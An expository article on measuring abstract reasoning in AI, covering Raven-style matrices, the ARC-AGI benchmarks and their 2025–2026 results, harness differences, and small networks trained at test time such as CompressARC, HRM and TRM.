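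Researchers can still compare models with people by measuring a profile of cognitive abilities against human norms, as Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) propose in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. A profile can show that a model is strong in one ability and weak in another, which a single score would not show.

### What new puzzles rule out

A newly generated puzzle could be in the training data only by coincidence. It may also remove the other advantages, depending on how much about it is new. The table shows what to expect from a model with only one kind of exposure.

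| Earlier exposure | New puzzle, same generator | New generator, usual rules | Rules outside the usual list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact test puzzles | No advantage | No advantage | No advantage |
| Other puzzles from the generator | Full advantage | Some advantage | Little advantage |
| The format and its usual rules | Full advantage | Full advantage | Little advantage |
| Reinforcement learning on similar puzzles | Full advantage | Most of the advantage | Some advantage |

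Reinforcement learning might help even with unfamiliar rules, because it can teach general habits such as checking a guess against every row. Such habits are much of what people mean by being good at reasoning, so learning them is hard to dismiss as a trick.

Webb and colleagues' digit matrices were new when they tested GPT-3 on them in 2022, so its score did not depend on having seen those puzzles or others from their program, but the matrices used the same rules as Raven's. Gemini 4 Argon's success on VisRO's shifted matrices is stronger evidence, because those puzzles were designed to differ from the standard version and may use different rules. The model may still have practised on other matrices during reinforcement learning.

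### Does knowing the usual rules disqualify a solver?

Raven wanted to measure how well people make sense of something confusing, and a solver that starts with a list of five rules has less to work out. The usual worry about coaching is greater for a model, because its training data may contain far more about these tests than any candidate has read.

People don't take the test in complete ignorance either. Mensa Norway teaches test-takers a rule before the first question, with a worked example explaining that every shape is black and each row repeats one shape. The students in Carpenter and colleagues' study could describe most of the rule types without being taught them.

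Knowing the rules is also far from enough, because a solver still has to work out which ones apply and keep track of them. FAIRAVEN had nearly all the rules and still failed about a third of its problems.

The second argument is better if the aim is to compare models with ordinary adults. Many adults know what matrices look like, so that general knowledge should not disqualify a model. A model should be disqualified if it has memorized the answers or practiced on thousands of matrices, whether from the test's own generator or during reinforcement learning, because no ordinary test-taker has had similar preparation.

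However, testing whether a model can discover a rule it has never seen requires a puzzle whose rule is not one of the usual Raven's rules. A conventional matrix can't test this in a model that has learned those rules from its training data, even if the puzzle itself has been kept secret.

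## Can models find the rule of a new grid puzzle from a few examples?

A solver that knows the usual Raven rules only has to work out which of them apply. That knowledge helps much less with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, because each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to find from a few examples. In May 2025, the leading models solved about 3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%.

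### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the left-hand grid of every pair into the right-hand grid. The solver then receives a new left-hand grid and has to draw its partner. In this small invented puzzle, each number stands for a colour and 0 is the black background:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 2 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 4     ? ? ?
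0 0 0  →  0 2 0      3 0 0  →  3 0 0      1 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     3 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits the rule "fill the whole column", but Example 2 rules it out, because the cell above the 3 stays black. Both examples fit "extend every coloured cell down to the bottom edge". The test grid has two coloured cells instead of one, in colours the examples don't use, so the solver also has to realise that the particular colour doesn't matter and that each cell gets its own line. In the correct answer, the right-hand column is all 4s and the left-hand column has a 1 in its lower two rows.

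A Raven matrix works much the same way, with two complete rows in place of the examples. But five kinds of rule cover almost all of Raven's Advanced problems, while ARC's designers try to give every puzzle a new rule. They build the rules from ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several ARC puzzles also use logical operations such as AND and OR, which are missing from Chollet's list of these ideas. ARC therefore shares some rules with matrix datasets like PGM.

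The solver also has to draw the answer instead of choosing it. With ten colours, there are a billion ways to fill even a 3×3 grid, and every cell has to be right, so random guessing almost never works. The solver also has no answer options to compare, which rules out shortcuts like the one in RAVEN.

ARC allows two answers for each test grid. In the official competition, a program submits both together, so it gets no feedback on the first before giving the second. The second answer mainly helps a solver that has found two plausible rules and has no basis for choosing between them.

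### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula is roughly

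$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has seen. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it has had. A network that scores 98% on PGM after training on 1.2 million puzzles does badly by this measure, because it has had so much experience and the test puzzles hardly differ from the training ones. Carpenter and colleagues' BETTERAVEN had no practice, but its designers gave it the rules, which count as priors.

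Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and an annual competition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the same idea to define artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that humans can, as efficiently as they can.

An ARC score covers only part of the formula. It measures how many new rules a system found, but not how much the system had practised on similar puzzles beforehand.

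### From 3% to 95.8%

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Chollet called the jump "surprising and important". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says the test used 100 private puzzles, so o3 could not have found the answers online.

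ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3, now at medium effort, scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. No system in that comparison scored higher on the second, and the paper treats anything below 5% as noise.

People also find ARC-AGI-2 harder than ARC-AGI-1, but the difference is much smaller than it is for models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives average human scores of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The human score of 100% that often appears beside the models' scores means only that every puzzle was solved by at least one person. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed every evaluation puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.

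The models' scores rose quickly. This selection for 2026 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| October 2026 | Reflection's Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| November 2026 | Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |
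| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| – | Average person | 76% | 60% |

In March 2026 *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and found that every one lost between 23% and 77% of its score on the second. The best models now lose less than three points, but weaker models can still lose much more. Beam 1.0, for example, does about as well as the average person on ARC-AGI-1 but less than half as well on ARC-AGI-2, so a good score on one set of new rules doesn't guarantee a good score on harder ones.

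Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from four generations of models, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This could mean that one or two of the puzzles contain a mistake or have more than one reasonable answer.

### The offline competition

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to the company's servers, a weakness it shares with TrackingAI's private IQ test. The annual competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, avoids this by running entries offline and basing the final ranking on puzzles that stay private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the 2026 target at 85% and, because this was the last year for ARC-AGI-2, promised the grand prize to the top entry.

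The ARC Prize 2026 results came out on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen's score came from the hidden puzzles. The 2025 winner had scored 24%.

These results are the best evidence that memorized answers do not explain the high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The entries had no internet access, and their designers never had the private puzzles. The designers could still have trained their systems on other ARC puzzles, since ARC Prize publishes a training set.

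### Writing and testing programs

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system uses an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write programs that turn one grid into another.

Several copies of the model, called agents, work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace. Each agent proposes a rule, writes it as a program and tests the program. Another agent, the "refiner", then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

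For the small puzzle, an agent might begin with a program that fills the whole column. The program would reproduce Example 1 but fail on Example 2, because it would colour the cell above the 3. The agent might then write:

```
for each column, working down from the second row:
    if the cell is 0, copy the cell above it
```

This program reproduces both examples, so the agent can run it on the test grid. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* describes a similar case in which a model's first program failed on an example. The model then guessed that the rule might involve gravity, and its new program passed.

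A rule written as a program can be checked exactly by running it on all the examples. This check would catch the kind of mistake GPT-4 sometimes made on I-RAVEN, where it predicted values that fitted only part of the matrix. A program that passes can still be wrong about the test grid, because two programs may produce the same outputs for the examples but different outputs for the new input.

Much of Frieder's work went into shrinking the model to fit the competition's hardware. Its 176 billion weights would need 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four Nvidia L4 chips have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. The system had twelve hours for the whole test. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition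 is Pattern-Matching*, there were 240 hidden puzzles, which would allow an average of three minutes each.

The language model had already learned a lot about programming. One of the entries Frieder selected also used weights trained with reinforcement learning, so practice contributed to at least that version. Other competition systems even change their weights using the test puzzle's own examples.

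Case and Danger's own system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that describe the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors for basic ideas. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, which would have been an excellent result in May 2025 but is far below 91.25%. The result shows that search without a neural network can solve some of the puzzles if the designer supplies suitable parts.

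### Does a right answer mean the intended rule?

In the small puzzle, a solver could get the right answer with the rule "give each cell the highest number at or above it in its column". The rule treats colours as quantities, which makes sense only in the text version, where 4 is more than 1. It would fail on a column with a 4 at the top and a 2 at the bottom, because it would replace the 2 with a 4. A person who thought of the colours as lines would probably stop the upper line at the lower cell.

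Melanie Mitchell and colleagues created ConceptARC to test whether a solver has grasped a particular concept. Its ARC-style puzzles are simpler than Chollet's and are divided into 16 groups. Each group is built around one concept, such as "inside and outside" or "extend to boundary", the idea behind the small puzzle. The puzzles in a group use its concept in different ways, so a narrow trick that works for one should fail on others.

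Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave these puzzles to people and to the leading models of 2025 in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They asked for the output grid and the rule in words, and judged whether each rule captured the intended concept. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy. But the models' rules relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often, so accuracy alone overstated how closely the models resembled people.

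When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models still stated the intended rule in many cases where they drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone therefore understated their ability to find rules from images. Drawing an answer from an image requires getting the position and colour of every cell right, which a Raven test does not require.

The rule a model states is also imperfect evidence, because the model may explain its answer badly. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 solved VRIQ puzzles that it had described incorrectly. The study also predates the models that score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody appears to have repeated it with them.

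*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) gives a model the grids as images to find the overall pattern, then as text to apply the rule cell by cell, and then as images again to check the result. This improved on text alone by at most about four points. The small gain suggests that text already contained most of the information those models could use.

ARC Prize's own tests give models the grids as text, with the picture already divided into cells and the colours labelled. Models still have to work out which cells form an object, whereas the text versions of RAVEN already identify the objects. But models don't have to tell one shade of grey from another or find the edges of a panel. The scores above 90% are therefore evidence about how well models find rules in text, and do not show that they could solve the same puzzles from images.

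### ARC-AGI-3: learning the rules by playing

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, are small games without instructions. At each step, the player receives a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. It has to find out by acting, then use what it learned on one level to play the next.

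The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are new to the game. A player gets 100% only by completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. This standard is hard for individuals to meet. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

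The best verified model scored 0.51% at launch. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had two scores, 70.3% and 100%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

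| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about this in July. The company found that the harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without special settings for each company keeps the comparison fair.

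The adapter score is more informative about whether a model can learn a game, because the human players also remembered their earlier thinking. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard score but behind it on the adapter score.

### Rule-finding, or search and practice?

Systems could get high ARC scores by trying a huge number of rules. The price of a test roughly indicates how much computation a system used for each puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, gives the prices for o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 Fast.

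| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $200 |
| o3 preview, more computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | over $1,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 48.5% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Competition winner, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.3% | $0.000035 |

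The early o3 result seems to have relied on long search, since each puzzle cost hundreds of dollars to solve, even though an ordinary person has a good chance of solving one. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro got almost the same score for about 1/400 of the price. Prices also depend on hardware and on what a company chooses to charge, but such a large fall makes it unlikely that a model needs a vast search to do well on ARC-AGI-1.

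The competition supports the same conclusion for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. If that limit still applied in 2026, Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private puzzles on a budget of at most about 42 cents per puzzle. It may have tried many rules for each puzzle, as people also do.

It is harder to tell how much a model practiced on similar puzzles beforehand. These prices cover only the test, so a company could spend millions of dollars training a model on grid puzzles and still report a few cents per puzzle. OpenAI said that the o3 model it tested in December 2024 had trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training set, or about 300 puzzles. Its staff said this was a tiny part of the model's training and denied doing any work aimed specifically at the test.

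o3's 75.7% was not strictly a zero-shot score, because the model had already seen 300 such puzzles. That is very few compared with PGM's 1.2 million, and the test puzzles had different rules. Outsiders mostly can't tell how much the 2026 models were trained on grid puzzles, which suit reinforcement learning as well as matrices do.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* argues that o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 was not evidence of general intelligence. Every puzzle has a single correct answer and a simplest rule that produces it, and the examples contain everything the solver needs, so a system can succeed without exploring. This is a reasonable criticism of ARC as a test of general intelligence, but it matters much less for visual analogies, because a Raven matrix has the same structure. Unlike ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration, and the best models now do very well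 on it.

Two facts suggest that the models find new rules. The competition's private puzzles had their own rules, which no entrant could have practised, and a solver can't draw a whole grid correctly by luck. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It did not do this by trying every option, since every extra action lowers the score. Its runs cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090) because it needed fewer moves.

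However, scores have fallen sharply each time the format or difficulty changed. o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. People did not have this trouble when they first saw the new puzzles. This may mean that models do well only after their developers have had time to train them on the new kind of puzzle.

The experiments with harnesses weaken that inference for ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues left the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged but had it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35%. The system replayed games on which it had scored below 80 and kept the better result, and its designers could study the public games. But the score rose 82 points without further training, which shows that most of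 the original failure was not due to a lack of practice.

There is no similar experiment for the jump from 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Better general reasoning and more practice on grids could both have contributed, and the scores don't separate them. ARC-AGI-4 may be a cleaner test, because the models available on its release day will have had no chance to train on it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, with puzzles that call for new ideas instead of new uses of familiar ones.

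## How much can a network learn from the test puzzle itself?

Outsiders can't tell how many grid puzzles GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals trained on. The designers of much smaller networks usually publish what their networks trained on, and a few of these networks trained only on the puzzle being solved. An ARC puzzle includes examples with their answers, so a network can train on those during the test.

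### Test-time training, step by step

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied this method to Meta's Llama 3 language models. Here is how it would work on the small puzzle from the last section, in which every coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge:

1. The program holds out Example 1 and uses it as a question, with Example 2 as the only demonstration. It then swaps the two, which gives a second practice puzzle.
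2. It makes more practice puzzles by rotating, flipping and recolouring these two. Every grid in a practice puzzle changes in the same way, so the puzzle still has a consistent rule.
3. It trains the model to produce the held-out answers. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.
4. The model answers several rotated or flipped versions of the real puzzle. The program turns the answers back to the original orientation and submits the two most common ones.
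5. The program discards the adapter, so the next puzzle starts from the original model.

With Example 1 held out, a quarter-turn clockwise and new colours would give this practice puzzle:

```
Demonstration        Question
0 5 0     5 5 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 7  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Cells now extend to the left, and the answer is a middle row of 7s. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice puzzles for each real one.

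Their main model had eight billion weights and had already been trained on synthetic ARC-style puzzles. Test-time training raised its score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combined with another team's model and program-writing system, it reached 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2% that they cite. The combined system scored only 47.5% on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that Llama 3 may have been trained on the public puzzles.

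In a test on 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 16 fewer, a drop of 55%, when it trained without the rotated and recoloured copies. It solved 11 fewer when it trained on each input-output pair on its own, without another pair as a demonstration. Practice at using one example to work out another apparently helped the model more than memorising the pairs.

The leading systems of 2026 can learn from a puzzle without changing any weights. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Frieder's agents keep files recording which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out.

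### CompressARC and the shortest description

Akyürek and colleagues' model started with a great deal of general knowledge. CompressARC, the system Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), starts each puzzle with new random weights and has only that puzzle to learn from.

CompressARC relies on the principle of minimum description length, which is that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. With ten possible colours, one cell takes about 3.3 bits to record and a 3×3 grid takes about 30. The small puzzle has five known grids, so recording them all cell by cell takes about 150 bits. A description that includes the rule can leave out the two right-hand grids, so it takes about 90 bits plus the length of the rule. The saving grows with the number of examples.

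The description also has to fill in the missing grid, but it can put anything there. Making an exception for that grid would take extra instructions, so the shortest description should fill it in with the same rule it uses for the other grids, which gives the answer.

Nobody can search through every possible description, so CompressARC uses a neural network instead. The network turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a complete set of grids. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of $z$ to minimise

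$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{predicted grids},\ \text{known grids})$$

The first term measures how much information $z$ carries about the puzzle. It compares the learned distribution, $N(\mu,\Sigma)$, with pure noise, $N(0,I)$. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

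A number left as noise ($\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$) adds nothing to the description's length, while one held close to 3 ($\mu = 3$, $\sigma = 0.1$) adds 6.3 units, or about 9 bits. The second term is the information needed to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. If the network gives a cell's true colour a probability of 50%, the correction takes one bit, and at 10% it takes 3.3 bits. Liao and Gu treat the rest of the description's length as a constant, so training pushes the network to reproduce the known grids with as little stored information as possible.

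The network has only 76,000 weights. After 2,000 training steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, it had solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. ARC Prize reports a score of about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Liao and Gu followed the network's progress on a puzzle in which light blue lines divide a grid into boxes. The colour of each box depends on its position. For example, the top box is red, the bottom one blue and the middle one magenta. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines. After 350 it had the right colours for the boxes at the sides but had not settled on a colour for the middle one, and by 1,500 it had finished.

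They then examined $z$ and found that 14 of its 18 blocks of numbers had lost all their information. The other four stored the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is very close to how a person would state the rule. But this was a lucky run. In some repeats, one of these four blocks also lost its information, and the network then typically got the answer wrong.

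CompressARC did not train on other puzzles, but it had a lot of built-in knowledge. Its design treats all colours alike and favours no rotation or reflection. It also includes operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell and carrying the highest value along a line. Carrying values down a column is almost all it takes to solve the small puzzle. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help design these operations, though the network never trained on them. A standard image network trained on only the test puzzle's examples solved just 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, so the design and the compression objective clearly mattered a lot.

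### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights that reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Its design, inspired by the brain, combines a slow "planner" with a fast "worker". The two exchange information for a few rounds, then the network produces an answer and either stops or goes back to improve it.

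ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It also describes experiments to find which parts of the system produced the gains.

The planner and worker made little difference. When ARC Prize trained an ordinary transformer of the same size in the same way, it scored within about five points of HRM. Repeatedly improving the answer mattered much more. One round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass when both were tested with only one pass.

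At the test, HRM receives the new left-hand grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but none of the examples. It must already have learned from the examples, during training, which rule goes with that number. HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training unless someone trains it again.

Sapient trained HRM on the examples from 960 puzzles, but not on the test answers: 400 public training puzzles, 160 from ConceptARC and the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the first two groups, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concludes that most of HRM's performance comes from training on the evaluation puzzles, and that the network is essentially doing test-time training without pretraining. The training stores a rule in the network's weights, much as a programmer would write it in code, but nobody can read the rule directly from the weights.

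### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, simplifies HRM to a single network with about seven million weights. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. At each step, it updates the working numbers several times using the question and the current draft, then revises the draft. ARC Prize says TRM can take up to 16 of these steps.

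TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM, it trained on the examples from the test puzzles along with other public puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that this training took far more computation than the competition allowed. The paper describes a version that first trained on 1,280 public puzzles for more than 700,000 steps, which let it then train on the competition's puzzles within the limit.

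The researcher who publishes as mvakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the figure of seven million weights is also misleading. TRM learns a separate set of numbers for each version of each puzzle, and these add more than 100 million weights. The researcher thinks this makes TRM "more like a lookup table". The comparison is partly fair because the network looks up which rule to use, but it still has to apply that rule to a grid it has never trained on.

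### From-scratch networks in 2026

The researcher mvakde trained an ordinary transformer from random weights and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. The run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network has no loop for improving its answers, so these scores don't require recursion.

Other parts of the design mattered more. Removing either the network's representation of each cell's position in the grid or the separate numbers for each puzzle lowered the score to 24%. The network scored 20% when mvakde trained it on each puzzle alone. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would do about as well as CompressARC if trained that way. This result makes the guess more plausible, though it comes from a different network.

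In Akyürek and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on many puzzles at once hurt performance. Their model solved seven fewer puzzles with one shared adapter than with a separate adapter for each. It had already learned a lot about patterns and grids, so the other puzzles may mostly have interfered. A network that starts with random weights hasn't learned these things, so the other puzzles may help it more.

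Later work has improved TRM slightly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with similar training data. The best ARC-AGI-2 result for a small network is much higher. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. That is more than four times TRM's score and higher than the 24.03% that won the 2025 competition on the private puzzles. Faisal does not name the network's designers or describe its training data. "From scratch" means only that the network started with random weights, so it could still have practised on millions of synthetic puzzles.

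### How much does practice beforehand add?

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) varied the two kinds of training separately. They used two networks, TRM and VARC. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) introduced VARC, a vision network with 18 million weights that treats a puzzle as a picture to turn into another picture. Both networks trained on one test puzzle at a time and returned to their earlier weights before the next.

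| Network | No earlier practice, best score | Practice on the public training puzzles, best score |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |

In its original form, VARC trained on about 400,000 synthetic examples as well as the test puzzle, and scored 54.5%. Without the synthetic examples, it started from random weights and still scored 35.5%, so most of its score came from training on the test puzzle. That is well above the 20% scored by CompressARC, which also starts from random weights, even though VARC has a more ordinary design. VARC trains on rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzle's examples, which give it some of the knowledge that Liao and Gu built into CompressARC.

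More training on the test puzzle improved both networks in every comparison. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measure the amount as

$$B = D \times V \times P$$

where $D$ is the number of examples in the puzzle, $V$ the number of versions of it, and $P$ how many times the network trains on each version. At the higher setting, a typical puzzle had 3 examples in 1,001 versions, with 100 presentations of each, or 300,300 in all. This took about half an hour per puzzle for VARC on a powerful chip. They ran each condition only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

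Training beforehand can also replace training during the test. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that trained on public puzzles, synthetic puzzles and privately curated examples, then learned each test puzzle's rule from the examples in its input. The network solved 29.5% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, taking less than a second per puzzle.

### What each system had trained on

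The table lists everything each system trained on except the examples in the puzzle it was answering. The scores are for the public evaluation puzzles unless marked otherwise.

| System | Other training material | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 20% | about 4% |
| mvakde's transformer, one puzzle at a time | None | 20% | – |
| TRM, one puzzle at a time | None | 19.6% | – |
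| VARC, one puzzle at a time | None | 35.5% | – |
| AlexNot (no neural network) | None | – | 13.3% |
| HRM, reduced training | Examples from other test puzzles | 31% | – |
| HRM | Examples from other test puzzles, public training puzzles, ConceptARC | 41% (hidden puzzles: 32%) | 2% (hidden puzzles) |
| TRM | Examples from other test puzzles, public training puzzles, ConceptARC | 45% | 8% |
| mvakde's transformer | Examples from other test puzzles, public training puzzles, ConceptARC | 44% | 7% |
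| VARC, original form | Public training puzzles, synthetic puzzles | 54.5% | – |
| BDH-CQ | Public training puzzles, ConceptARC, synthetic puzzles, privately curated examples | 29.5% | – |
| Akyürek and colleagues' model | General text, synthetic puzzles | 47.1% | – |
| 76-million-weight network | Not reported | – | 35.7% (leaderboard) |

Liao and Gu cite a brute-force search through possible rules that solved 40% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles without any learning, which makes the networks' scores on that test look less impressive. According to Case and Danger, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed the puzzles that such a search could solve. The small networks did badly on the remaining puzzles.

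AlexNot, Case and Danger's program-search system, did better than most of them. Like CompressARC, it looks for a short description of the puzzle. It starts with many candidate programs, repeatedly changes them using its pattern detectors as a guide, and keeps the better ones. It needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that the two approaches work better together. AlexNot's advantage over the small networks can't come from training data, because AlexNot had none.

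### Do thousands of weight updates count as a first attempt?

Under ARC's rules, answers from a network trained on the test puzzle's own examples still count as a first attempt, because every solver receives those examples and the network gets no feedback before it submits its answers. A person who thinks of "fill the whole column" and drops it after checking Example 2 is also learning from the puzzle. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error, does something similar much more slowly.

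All 300,300 presentations come from the same three examples, so repeating them gives the network no new evidence about the rule. The rotated copies add only the designers' knowledge that a turned or recoloured puzzle is still valid. The network is therefore still making its first attempt, even though so many presentations might ordinarily be called practice. The number of updates is a good measure of how inefficiently a network learns. CompressARC also needs about 20 minutes for the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while people took a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Case and Danger.

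Training on the other test puzzles is harder to defend. mvakde denies that this is "training on test", because the network never trains on the hidden answers, but accepts that training on all the puzzles at once is a valid concern. If a network trains on the examples from 400 puzzles before answering any of them, it has practised each time on solved examples from 399 other puzzles. For mvakde's network, this practice and the public training puzzles together raised the score from 20% to 44%. HRM, TRM and the full version of mvakde's transformer therefore had practice before they solved their puzzles, although they never trained on the answers they had to give.

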